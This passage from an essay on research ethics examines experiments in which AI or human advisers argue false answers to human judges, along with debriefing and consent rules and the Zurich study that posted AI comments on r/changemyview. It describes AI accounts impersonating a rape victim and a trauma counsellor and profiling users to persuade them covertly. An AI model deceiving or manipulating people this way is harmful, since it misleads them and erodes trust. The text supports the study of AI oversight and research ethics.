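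The standard on debriefing demands more. Some participants will have accepted a false claim about a medicine, and a single line giving the correct answer may not be a reasonable step when somebody's health depends on it. How many people would leave with the false belief depends on how well the correction works. Assume, for illustration, that dishonest advisers fool 40% of participants, as the human ones did in the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, and that the correction fails for one person in ten. The number who stay mistaken is

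$$1000 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 20.$$

If one participant in ten takes such tablets, two of those 20 people now believe that they can safely stop.

Reviewers could disagree about whether this exceeds minimal risk. A cautious board would probably decide that the study was not benign and review it in full, because the possible harm includes a stroke and people don't ordinarily spend ten minutes with an adviser built to mislead them that answers each of their doubts in turn. A researcher could object that people see bad health advice online every day, so one more instance adds little to the risk of ordinary life.

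After full review, the board may still approve a study above minimal risk if the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, which include the importance of the knowledge. It might require the researchers to exclude anyone who takes blood-pressure tablets. That would remove most of the danger, but the study would also lose the people who have the strongest reason to think carefully about the question.

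The medicine question could be replaced with one about why a lighthouse keeper burned a letter in a short story that none of the participants has read. With the same adviser, odds and success rate, twenty people would still stay mistaken, but only about the letter. This study would clearly pose minimal risk and should qualify for the exemption, and a short explanation would be enough for the debriefing.

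The two versions diverge further if the researchers tell participants less. The table shows how a board would probably rule under the Common Rule.

| What participants know beforehand | Short story | Blood-pressure tablets |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser may argue for a false answer, and how often this happens | Exempt | Full review; approval possible |
| The researchers will mislead them about the study, but not how | Exempt | Not exempt; needs altered consent, which requires minimal risk |
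| Nothing; the researchers present the adviser as helpful | Not exempt; altered consent possible | Altered consent very unlikely |

For the short story, greater secrecy mostly means more paperwork for the researchers, but for the medicine it can end the experiment. A person who trusts the adviser is more likely to act on its advice, and the researchers then can't claim that the risk is minimal. The APA's standards lead to a similar result, because researchers who could have used a harmless question would struggle to show that they needed to deceive people about a medicine.

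### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Everyone in this imagined experiment at least knows that they are in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on people who did not know they were being studied, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind.

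Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, another model ranked them, and the team posted the top-ranked reply after a random delay. Khan and colleagues selected arguments for their judges in a similar way. For some replies, a model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from earlier posts.

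Many of the comments included invented life stories. In *META*, their post to the forum, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators later released an archive of 1,532 comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of them claimed some personal identity or experience.

The team's draft paper reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as people. These results come from an unpublished draft, and the moderators pointed out that they are hard to interpret because the team used several models for different tasks.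 A delta also records what a poster said in a forum that rewards open-mindedness, which may differ from what she believes a week later.

The researchers said the secrecy was needed to keep the study valid. They told the moderators that disclosing to users that an AI had written the comments would have made the study "unfeasible". They regarded the topic as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it was harmless. In a later reply, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they argued that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

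This argument is partly sound. Laboratory volunteers know they are being studied, and people who know they are arguing with a machine may respond to that fact more than to its arguments. An experiment that disclosed its AI comments would have answered a different question. But under the Common Rule, the argument would satisfy only the condition that the research can't practicably proceed with ordinary consent. It doesn't establish that the risk was minimal or that the secrecy left users' rights and welfare intact. The researchers may also have needed to conceal that the commenter was a machine, but that doesn't explain why it had to pose as a rape survivor or profile the person it was addressing.

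The moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. A refusal would certainly have stopped the experiment, but the fact that people would say no doesn't make research impracticable in the sense that excuses researchers from asking.

They also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, since OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method couldn't have measured how users respond to a machine they take for a person. Kalla (2026) later used a better alternative in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 participants to different chatbot conditions. In one, a custom-built chatbot argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly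 persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla's experiment still involved stealth, and it doesn't measure what happens on a public forum. But it suggests that researchers can study covert persuasion without posting as invented people in an existing community.

The university told the moderators that the experiment's risks, such as trauma, were minimal. But Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In the same article, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University described a harm to the forum itself, whose members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. The Common Rule offers little protection against that harm, because its conditions for altering consent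 concern the rights and welfare of individual participants.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that before waiving consent she would have checked that the risk was low, that no other method would work, that the study was valuable enough to justify the waiver, and that a debriefing would let people remove their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils. She thought the false trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen this if she had been on the committee.

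That difficulty arose partly from how the project got its approval. The researchers had applied under a provision for group applications, which lets a team seek approval before it has settled the details of each study. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The commission had also expressed doubts from the start, though its advice was not legally binding. In a statement to 404 Media, published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said that the commission had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

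The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The ethics commission issued a formal warning to the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. The university had at first defended publication as proportionate to the value of the findings. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that by late May the researchers had apologised and said they would not publish.

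Later changes at the university seem modest. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), the faculty's guidance on ethics applications, still allows group applications for up to four years. A change of plan requires a new application only if it turns a "no" on the ethics checklist into a "yes", and the researchers are responsible for checking this. The guidance has no specific rule on online communities, but it requires researchers to explain any deception immediately after data collection. If they gathered data covertly, they must also get each participant's written consent to use it, so notifying the moderators would not have been enough.

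### Whom the rules bind

A private company running the same experiment with its own money and staff would generally not have needed an ethics board's approval. The Common Rule applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. American universities usually have policies extending similar review to their other research, but a company needs it only if it accepts federal money or works in an area with its own rules, such as drug trials. Maryland is an exception, because its law applies the federal requirements to research on people regardless of who pays for it. The APA's code binds the association's members, but few people who run debate experiments are psychologists.

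Switzerland has a similar gap. According to University of Zurich guidance, its Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the body. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside the Act, so the Reddit experiment went to a faculty commission that could advise the researchers but not stop them.

A Facebook study published in 2014 shows how easily an experiment can fall outside the American rules. A Facebook employee and two academics reported that the company had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed the emotional tone of their posts. Cornell University's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had conducted the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which normally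 requires authors to follow the Common Rule. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule.

Ordinary law still applies to companies. An AI developer that lied to its judges might breach consumer-protection law or its contract with them, and data-protection law limits what it can do with their records. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. None of these laws gives judges an independent assessment of the experiment before it starts, which an ethics board is supposed to provide.

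Companies can arrange such an assessment voluntarily. Google DeepMind has an internal committee for research on human behaviour, and commercial ethics boards review studies for a fee. Publication adds some pressure. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to state in a checklist whether they told participants about the risks and obtained approval from an ethics board or its equivalent. But whether they need approval depends on the rules of their country and institution, so a company that doesn't need it can truthfully report that it had none. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement, made after the Reddit experiment, that urged journals, peer reviewers and ethics boards to pay more attention to the safety of communities.

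Journals and conferences can act only on work submitted to them. An AI company that wants to know which arguments fool its own paid raters has little reason to publish the most successful ones, and it can run the test without showing the design to anyone outside the company.

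## The rule against deception in experimental economics

Experimental economists are stricter about deception than psychologists. They pay people to make choices under announced rules, and their professional norm forbids lying about those rules. The journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that use deception, and reviewers at other economics journals often reject them. Economists generally can't argue, as psychologists may, that a study is valuable enough to justify a lie, because the norm exists mainly to protect other researchers, who need participants to believe their instructions.

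Economists usually trace the rule to Sidney Siegel, a psychologist and statistician active in the 1950s and 1960s. Vernon Smith and Charles Plott, two founders of experimental economics, established it over the following decades. Their method depended on participants believing what they were told. To study a market, an experimenter might promise to pay one participant $5 for a token and another $3, then watch them trade. If the participants doubt the promise, the experimenter no longer knows what the token is worth to them. Experiments with human judges depend on much the same trust when the experimenter offers a bonus for correct verdicts or announces how often advisers lie.

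Everyone who recruits from a participant pool relies on the same trust. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, compare it to clean water, which a few people can use up at everyone else's expense. Suppose a lie saves one team $2,000 but makes participants suspicious, which costs each of the next 20 studies $300 in extra recruitment and unusable answers. If the team runs only one of those studies, it comes out $1,700 ahead, while the other researchers lose $5,700 between them. In general, if the lie is worth *B* to the team and costs each later study *c*, the team gains when

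$$B > kc,$$

where *k* is the number of later studies it runs itself. Researchers as a whole gain only when *B* > *nc*, where *n* counts everyone's later studies. A team deciding for itself will therefore deceive too often, even if it weighs its own costs and benefits correctly.

This argument is only as strong as *c* is large, and economists and psychologists have disagreed about its size for decades.

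### How suspicion could reach the next study

In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) describe an experiment as a game in which the researcher chooses whether to be honest and the participant chooses whether to believe her. Several things have to happen for a lie in one study to damage another study.

Deception can make a participant less trusting only once she finds out about it. She often finds out from the debriefing, so the disclosure that psychology's ethics code requires for her protection can also reduce her trust. In a 1998 experiment that Ortmann and Hertwig describe, Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff gave people made-up feedback on a reading task and later told only some of them that it was false. Those who learned the truth expected to be more suspicious of experimenters in future, although they did not seem to think less of psychologists in general.

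For deception in one experiment to affect later ones, a participant who learns she was deceived must come to distrust other researchers too. She may then stop volunteering, which changes who takes part in later studies, or she may return and try to guess what the experimenter is hiding, which changes how she behaves in them.

People can also become suspicious without having been deceived themselves. They hear stories from friends, read about experiments in the news or study Milgram in a psychology course. On an island in Maine, Ortmann or Hertwig overheard one hiker telling another about an experiment, published a couple of years earlier, in which the researchers' accomplices bumped into men and insulted them.

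In the most vivid case, one of six jurors in a 1980s mock-jury experiment had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five wondered whether it was real, and two looked for hidden observers while helping. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. One incident with six people can't show how common such suspicion is, but it shows that second-hand knowledge of deception can affect behaviour when the stakes are high.

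### What the experiments found

Ortmann and Hertwig searched the psychology literature for evidence of each step. They found that first-hand experience of deception made people expect more of it. In one survey of 255 psychology students, a single experience was enough. Nine experiments had examined whether being deceived changed people's behaviour in a later study, and the results were mixed. The effect seemed to depend partly on how similar the two studies were.

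They found little evidence that deception damages researchers' reputation among people who have only heard about it. Such damage is hard to measure, and psychologists may also have avoided it by constantly recruiting new students. In one survey, 93.4% of 242 American psychology departments recruited from introductory courses.

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested the economists' worry by breaking the rule in *To deceive or not to deceive*. At a laboratory in Berkeley, California, 261 people played a trust game. One player received $20 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers told everyone that their partner was a person. This was true for 132 participants, but the other 129 played against a program that imitated earlier human players, and learned this while waiting for their money.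 Two to three weeks later, an invitation in a different researcher's name offered all 261 an extra $10 to take part in a new experiment.

Of the deceived participants, 51% came back, compared with 58% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a return rate about 5 percentage points higher in the deceived group to one 19 points lower. The effect was clearer among women, with 43% returning after deception and 66% without it. This was the only difference in return rates that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Deceived men returned more often than other men. The extra $10 may also have hidden some people's reluctance to return.

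The people who returned played new games that involved no deception. Overall, the deceived group shared about as much money with a stranger and cooperated about as often as the others. But 13.8% of the deceived group made inconsistent choices between gambles, compared with 2.6% of the others, perhaps because they no longer took the task seriously. The groups were small, so these percentages represent only nine people and two people. Jamison and colleagues found that both psychologists and economists thought the results supported what they already believed.

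Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) report in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* that a later replication lost only 8% of its participants between sessions and found no difference in behaviour.

Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2020) tested whether being deceived in ordinary research affects how participants behave in later studies. According to a summary by the Psychonomic Society, which published the work, they first surveyed more than 500 researchers and confirmed that economists thought bans on deception important while psychologists thought them harmful. They then recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools to play games about sharing money, without deceiving any of them. Participants who reported past deception were no more suspicious than the others, and suspicious participants played no differently from trusting ones. A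 follow-up analysis favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by more than 30 to 1.

This is good evidence that suspicion is not ruining ordinary economic games. It is less convincing on who is suspicious, because the sample missed anyone who had stopped volunteering after a bad experience, and the researchers had to rely on participants to admit their suspicion. *Assessing the adequacy of postexperimental inquiries* reports direct tests in which participants were often unwilling to admit suspicion or prior knowledge of a study, though a reward and a computer questionnaire helped modestly.

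Rahwan and colleagues ran the largest experiments, with 927 and 1,209 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform. Participants reported coin flips or a die roll for up to 50 cents and could earn more by lying. The researchers told some of them the study's true purpose, gave others incomplete information and told others a false purpose. In the second experiment, they told one group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns", hoping to make people suspicious. This description did raise suspicion, but none of the descriptions had a robust effect on honesty, and neither did past experience of deception.

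The cost *c* is therefore probably small when the lie is mild and the next task is unrelated. Someone reporting a coin flip earns the same money whatever the study is really about, so a false stated purpose gives her little reason to change her answer. A judge, however, has to decide how far to believe an adviser, partly from what the researchers tell her about him. If they lied about this last time, she has a reason to discount the same statement next time. Her next study is also likely to resemble the last one closely, and the older experiments suggest that the effects are strongest when the studies are similar.

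### Arguments for lifting the ban

The economist Shane Bonetti argued in 1998 that his colleagues were giving up a useful method without good evidence that it did harm. Deception can distract participants from the behaviour under study, so they act more naturally. Allan Kimmel, a psychologist, argued in the same year that participants rarely resent deception and that the effects of suspicion are negligible. Arndt Bröder, another psychologist, argued that some socially important questions cannot be studied without deception. People who know that an experiment is about conformity, for example, may take care not to conform.

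The economist John Hey replied that there is "a world of difference" between leaving things out and telling people "the wrong things". An experimenter can often hide a hypothesis by not mentioning it. The economists Tanga McDaniel and Chris Starmer thought Bonetti had underestimated how much deception harms other researchers.

Hertwig and Ortmann answered the psychologists by reviewing the studies, and found mixed evidence on resentment. Some deceived participants enjoyed their experiments more than other people did, while others were annoyed and thought the research worthless. The effects of suspicion were not always negligible, particularly in experiments on conformity. Hertwig and Ortmann also doubted that psychologists reserved deception for questions that required it, since 63 of the 117 studies that the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* published in 2002 used deception. The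 economist Nicholas Bardsley had meanwhile repeated, without deception, an experiment that Bonetti had cited as impossible without it.

Other evidence supports Kimmel on resentment. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* reports an experiment in which misleading instructions and false feedback did not harm participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter was harmful. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that ethics boards now examine deceptive methods strictly. Hertwig and Ortmann respond that these boards mostly consider harm to participants, and give less weight to harm to other researchers' data.

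The later experiments support Bonetti's view of how much damage deception does on average, but they don't address McDaniel and Starmer's complaint that the researchers who suffer the damage had no say in the decision to deceive. Some economists now accept a compromise. In 2014, David Cooper proposed allowing deception if it causes no unusual harm, the study would be prohibitively difficult without it, participants are properly debriefed, and the results are valuable enough. Psychologists already have similar conditions.

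### False statements and omissions

Economists agree that lying breaks their rule, but they disagree about silence and misleading wording. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* follows the usual definition, which counts false statements as deception but not withholding a hypothesis or the range of experimental conditions. Ortmann and Hertwig think this definition is too narrow. Participants arrive assuming, for instance, that the other people in the room are also participants, and an experimenter who silently violates such an assumption may cause as much suspicion as one who lies.

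In a 2018 survey, 756 researchers in experimental economics rated seven disputed practices from 1 (not at all deceptive) to 7 (extremely deceptive). In 2020, 445 students from three universities' participant pools rated the same practices. The table gives the average ratings for five of the practices and the closest equivalent of each in a judge experiment.

| Practice | Researchers | Students | Equivalent in a judge experiment |
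|---|---|---|---|
| Using actors or scripted computers without telling participants | 5.33 | 4.20 | Letting judges think that an AI adviser is a person |
| Relying on participants to misread the instructions | 4.78 | 4.30 | Saying "some advisers may be wrong" when 90% are |
| Reporting an average from "a sample" of participants without saying it is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 | Showing the most persuasive of 16 arguments without saying how it was chosen |
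| Not telling people that they are in an experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 | Posting AI arguments on a public forum |
| Using participants' answers in a way they don't know about | 3.18 | 3.72 | Using judges' verdicts to make later arguments more misleading |

Researchers objected most to hidden actors and computers. Students were more bothered by not knowing that they were in an experiment, which is common in economists' field studies. Ratings also varied widely within each group, so an experimenter can follow the rule as she understands it and a reviewer may still think she has broken it.

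The students' other answers weaken the economists' argument. Only 27% knew that their laboratory prohibited deception, and only 21% thought it never deceived anyone. The ban may still keep participants from having bad experiences. But if most participants don't know about the ban, it can't be giving economists the trust they want to protect. Laboratories could fix this by telling people about the policy.

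### A game in which participants may lie

Economists also study lying without lying to their participants. The best-known method is the sender–receiver game in Uri Gneezy's "Deception: The Role of Consequences" (2005). The sender sees two ways to divide some money. In one version, option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while option B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $5. The receiver can't see these amounts. The sender tells the receiver which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses one.

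In this version, 36% of senders lied. When the lie still gained the sender $1 but cost the receiver $10, 17% lied. When it gained the sender $10 and cost the receiver $10, 52% lied. About 78% of receivers followed the advice. Gneezy expected some of them to believe a lie, and his experiment depended on it. But the sender told the lie, and Gneezy truthfully told receivers in the instructions that the message came from another participant.

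A consultancy has nearly the same structure, with the adviser as the sender and the judge as the receiver. Gneezy's senders chose whether to lie, whereas researchers assign false answers to advisers. This difference shouldn't matter under the economists' rule if the researchers tell the judge about the assignment, because she then has an accurate description of the experiment. The debates and consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran would pass for this reason. So would an experiment with an AI adviser, if the researchers tell the judge that the adviser is a machine and may be arguing for a false answer.

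An experiment would clearly break the rule if the researchers lied about the odds or about who the adviser was, for example by writing the advice themselves and attributing it to an AI system. Jason Collins, an economist who writes about behavioural science, has complained about fake AI advice in studies of how people work with AI. Researchers who invent the advice can set exactly how often the "AI" is wrong, but real systems make mistakes in patterns that invented advice may not reproduce. Participants who learn about the deception may also doubt the next AI adviser in a study, even if it is real.

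Economists disagree about cases in which researchers leave out information. Receivers in Gneezy's experiment did not know that the sender profited from misleading them, and economists accepted the experiment anyway. By that standard, researchers might be allowed to tell a judge only that an adviser will recommend an answer. Ortmann and Hertwig's point about default assumptions counts against this, because a judge who isn't warned that the adviser might lie will probably trust the adviser. Economists would likely disagree about Danry and colleagues' opening notice, which was accurate but didn't mention the deceptive feedback.

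The sender–receiver game also shows that the economists' rule does not require debriefing. Gneezy's receivers never learned whether the message they got was true. This is harmless when the lie costs a few dollars. But a judge experiment on vaccines that ended the same way could follow the rule and still leave people misinformed about their health, which psychology's standard on debriefing is meant to prevent.

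### Why trained judges are hard to replace

Researchers who recruit from a platform with many thousands of workers can find a replacement within minutes when someone leaves after a deceptive study, but debate researchers often can't. Khan and colleagues had 21 trained judges, and Michael and colleagues relied on 19 people. When a group at New York University later piloted debates about computer code, it hired people who had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Those people would have brought with them anything they had learned there about researchers' honesty.

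In the student survey, 25% said they would take part less often in a laboratory that they knew had deceived them. If the same share of 21 trained judges stopped volunteering, the next team would be about five judges short. It would also matter which five left. Suppose seven of the 21 are careful judges who are right 90% of the time and the other 14 are right 75% of the time, for an average of 80%. If five of the careful judges leave because of the deception, average accuracy falls to 77%. Debate would then appear to work less well, even though the debates and the remaining judges had not changed.

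Judges who stay can cause a larger error. Take the earlier consultancy with even odds, where honest advisers make a convincing case 80% of the time and dishonest ones 60%. A judge who believes the announced odds should be 57% confident in a convincing adviser. But if an earlier team lied to her about the odds, she may suspect that only 30% of advisers are honest this time. Her confidence should then be

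$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.36.$$

The judge now picks the opposite answer after reading the same argument and the same truthful instructions. The second team would attribute her answer to consultancy, although the first team's lie caused it.

Suspicion is useful in debate judges when it is directed at the debaters, since people who supervise AI systems ought to be wary. Jamison and colleagues raise the possibility that participants in economic experiments who suspect deception behave more as they do in everyday life. But a supervisor in a real company would normally have an accurate description of her task, and a debate experiment should reproduce that.

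Psychologists usually respond by recruiting people who have never been in an experiment, but new recruits lack the training that makes these judges useful. Berkeley's laboratory keeps two lists and moves people off the economists' list once a study has deceived them. That works for a large student population, but splitting 21 judges between two lists would leave too few on each. Online recruitment doesn't guarantee trusting participants either. Only 11% of the workers in Rahwan and colleagues' second experiment said that no researcher had ever deceived them.

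Debate researchers could at least keep a record of what each judge has been told and whether it was true, and pass that record to the next team that hires her. Hertwig and Ortmann point out that researchers who never deceive anyone are less likely to check for suspicion, so an honest team may not realise it needs such a record.

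## How long false beliefs last and what debriefing corrects

A record of what earlier teams told a judge helps the next team interpret her answers, but it doesn't correct false beliefs she still holds from the last experiment. Researchers rely on debriefing for that, but people who learn that the evidence for a belief was made up often give up only part of the belief. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, and one of its best-known demonstrations was also a test of debriefing.

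### The suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. They told some students that they had got 24 of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. In one of the two experiments, other students watched them do the task. All 204 participants were female.

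The researchers then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random. The students understood and accepted this. But those given high scores still thought they were better at the task than those given low scores did, and still expected to do better next time. The students who had watched kept their impressions too.

One explanation is that people look for reasons when they hear a result. A student with a high score might remember that she once helped a depressed friend, and decide that this made her perceptive. She did help the friend, so she still has that reason after the researchers withdraw the score. A judge can do the same with an argument. If a dishonest adviser persuades her that Pashkov armed the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, she may think of how often Cold War agents did such things. They did, so the wrong answer may still seem plausible to her after she learns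 the right one.

Some students got a longer debriefing, in which Ross and colleagues also explained perseverance and how it works. This "process" debriefing generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves. It may work less well on a judge, because her belief, like those of the students who watched, is about something other than herself.

A judge can also come away with a false belief about her own ability. Suppose researchers generate thousands of arguments, show her the one most likely to fool her, and then truthfully tell her that it did. She may conclude that she is gullible, although nearly anyone would have made the same mistake. *Debriefed but still troubled* (Miketta and Friese, 2019) examined debriefings after experiments that threaten people's self-esteem and found that ordinary ones did poorly. *What happens after debriefing* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reviewed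 this literature and found that more extensive and personal debriefings tend to do better. For a judge, the obvious addition is an explanation of how the researchers chose the argument.

### Retracted claims about the world

Beliefs about events are also hard to correct. In an experiment that the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that the closet was empty. Many readers remembered the correction, yet still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the smoke or the explosions. They did this less often if the messages also gave evidence of another cause, such as arson. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Similarly, evidence still affects jurors' verdicts after a judge has told them to disregard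 it.

Two meta-analyses found that misinformation continues to influence people after it is corrected, but their estimates of how much differ greatly. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05 between having seen the misinformation and still being influenced by it after a correction. Chan and colleagues (2017) found a large remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. An ethics board can't get a single failure rate for debriefing from these results, because too much depends on the claim and the correction.

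Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came later. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source of the misinformation. Chan and colleagues found that misinformation persisted more in people who had thought up reasons to support it. Judge experiments often create these difficulties, because a debater repeats its main claim over several turns and a judge who has to explain her verdict thinks up reasons for it.

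*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* tested ways to reduce people's belief in misinformation after it is retracted. Participants read about a page and a half of invented research suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their job. The researchers then told them that the research summary and its two case studies were made up. Some participants got awareness training, which resembles the process debriefing used in the suicide-note study, while others read counter-speech, a message arguing against the misinformation. Counter-speech worked best, which is encouraging for debate because the honest debater supplies it, though a strong opposing message may simply push people past the point where they started.

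### Debriefing after false memories and fake news

Greenspan and Loftus tested how well debriefing corrects small, specific falsehoods. In their first study, 373 students watched a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet while a woman in a gray jacket shouts at the victim. Some students then answered questions that mentioned, in passing, a red jacket and a stolen camera. A research assistant debriefed some of the students in person, but about a week later, some of them still gave the false details.

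The second study, with 439 participants, compared the usual debriefing with a longer one that also explained misinformation and how memory errors occur. When the longer debriefing named and described the false details, the misinformation had no measurable effect at the follow-up. Participants also found the longer debriefing a better experience. By this standard, Danry and colleagues' general disclosure was probably too vague.

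People can keep a false memory even after they stop believing the event happened. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment that gave people a false memory of a childhood hot-air balloon ride. After the debriefing, 38% of those who had formed the memory no longer believed in the ride but could still picture it. Only one person both remembered and believed it. Debriefing worked less well with children in another study, where nearly 40% still strongly endorsed false memories of choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO. *Unringing the bell* reports more success with people whom researchers had led to remember getting lost in a shopping centre at age five. The researchers debriefed them over a video call and explained where the invented event had come from.

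A judge's memory of a false claim matters if she later forgets that the claim was false. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a person who at first rejected a claim comes to accept it because she remembers the claim but forgets the warning that came with it. Researchers have to contact participants again to find out whether this happens.

In *Fool me twice* (2020), Gillian Murphy, Ciara Greene and colleagues contacted 630 people six months after showing them invented political stories and debriefing them on each one. These people were less likely than new participants to report false memories, both of the stories they had already seen and of new fake stories. People can forget a news story in six months anyway, so the result is little evidence of how well debriefing works in the first few weeks.

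Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, shortened the gap to one week. Their participants had read two of four invented stories about COVID-19, such as one about a drug company ignoring complications with its vaccine. After a detailed debriefing, false memories and beliefs about the stories declined. In the original study, a story about privacy problems with a contact-tracing app had reduced people's intention to download it by about 5%. A week later, such effects on planned behaviour had disappeared.

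The study has two weaknesses as evidence that the debriefing caused the improvement. First, the researchers debriefed everyone because they didn't want to leave people misinformed during a pandemic, so they had no undebriefed group for comparison. Instead, they compared new stories with ones that participants had already seen. Second, the final analysis included only 1,547 of the original 4,228 participants, and people who resented the experiment or distrusted the debriefing may have been less willing to return.

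Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, randomly varied whether people were debriefed before or after researchers measured their beliefs, and got a less reassuring result. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with a group that saw harmless material. Among people who had a standard debriefing before the measurement, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in that group. The debriefing seems to have removed about two-fifths of the effect, but the difference of 5.9 points has a standard error of 3.6, so it might have removed none of the effect or nearly all of it.

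These figures suggest that the earlier example about blood-pressure tablets was optimistic. In that example, correction failed for one person in ten, which left 20 of 1,000 participants mistaken. If it failed for 59% of the 200 people the adviser fooled, nearly 120 would leave with the false belief, and about 12 of them would be taking the tablets. This calculation is rough because the 59% is the share of the average shift in belief that remained, not the share of people who stayed mistaken. Correction may also work better for claims about tablets, which are less political than claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Clayton and colleagues found that standard debriefings worked more consistently on myths that few people care about, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

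They then designed a stronger debriefing for political claims. Participants saw a detailed fact-check right after answering the questions about their beliefs. They also had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for research purposes, next to a sentence stating that the claim was wrong. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this debriefing improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Debriefing people early without these additions had worked only for Democrats.

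An improvement of two points is large, but some of it may be compliance. A person who has just had to affirm that a claim is false will probably not rate it as true a minute later, even if she still believes it. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and whether it lasts.

The studies agree most on the need for debriefings to be specific. Debriefings that named each falsehood worked well even after a week, while vague ones often failed. Yet Greene and Murphy cite a review that found fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported a specific debriefing.

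### When nobody corrects what an AI said

The harm from a failed debriefing depends partly on how long a false belief would last without correction. If AI persuasion wore off overnight, an ethics board could worry less about failed debriefings.

The effect of AI persuasion doesn't always wear off, at least when the AI is arguing for the truth. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested whether evidence tailored to a person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory could weaken that belief. *Information 'Debunker' Chatbot Draws Attention* (2024), a summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, puts the average reduction at 20% among 2,190 Americans. The reduction had not shrunk when the researchers contacted participants again two months later.

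*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths (2025)* also moved people towards accurate beliefs, but with a weaker lasting effect. People who discussed a myth with an AI tutor initially improved more than those who read a textbook explanation. After two months, most of this advantage had gone, though both groups still did better than people who had received neither. The paper suggests that the tutor may have been persuasive at the time simply because its explanations were easy to follow, and that this effect needs later reinforcement. It also acknowledges that the effect of any single lesson might fade this way.

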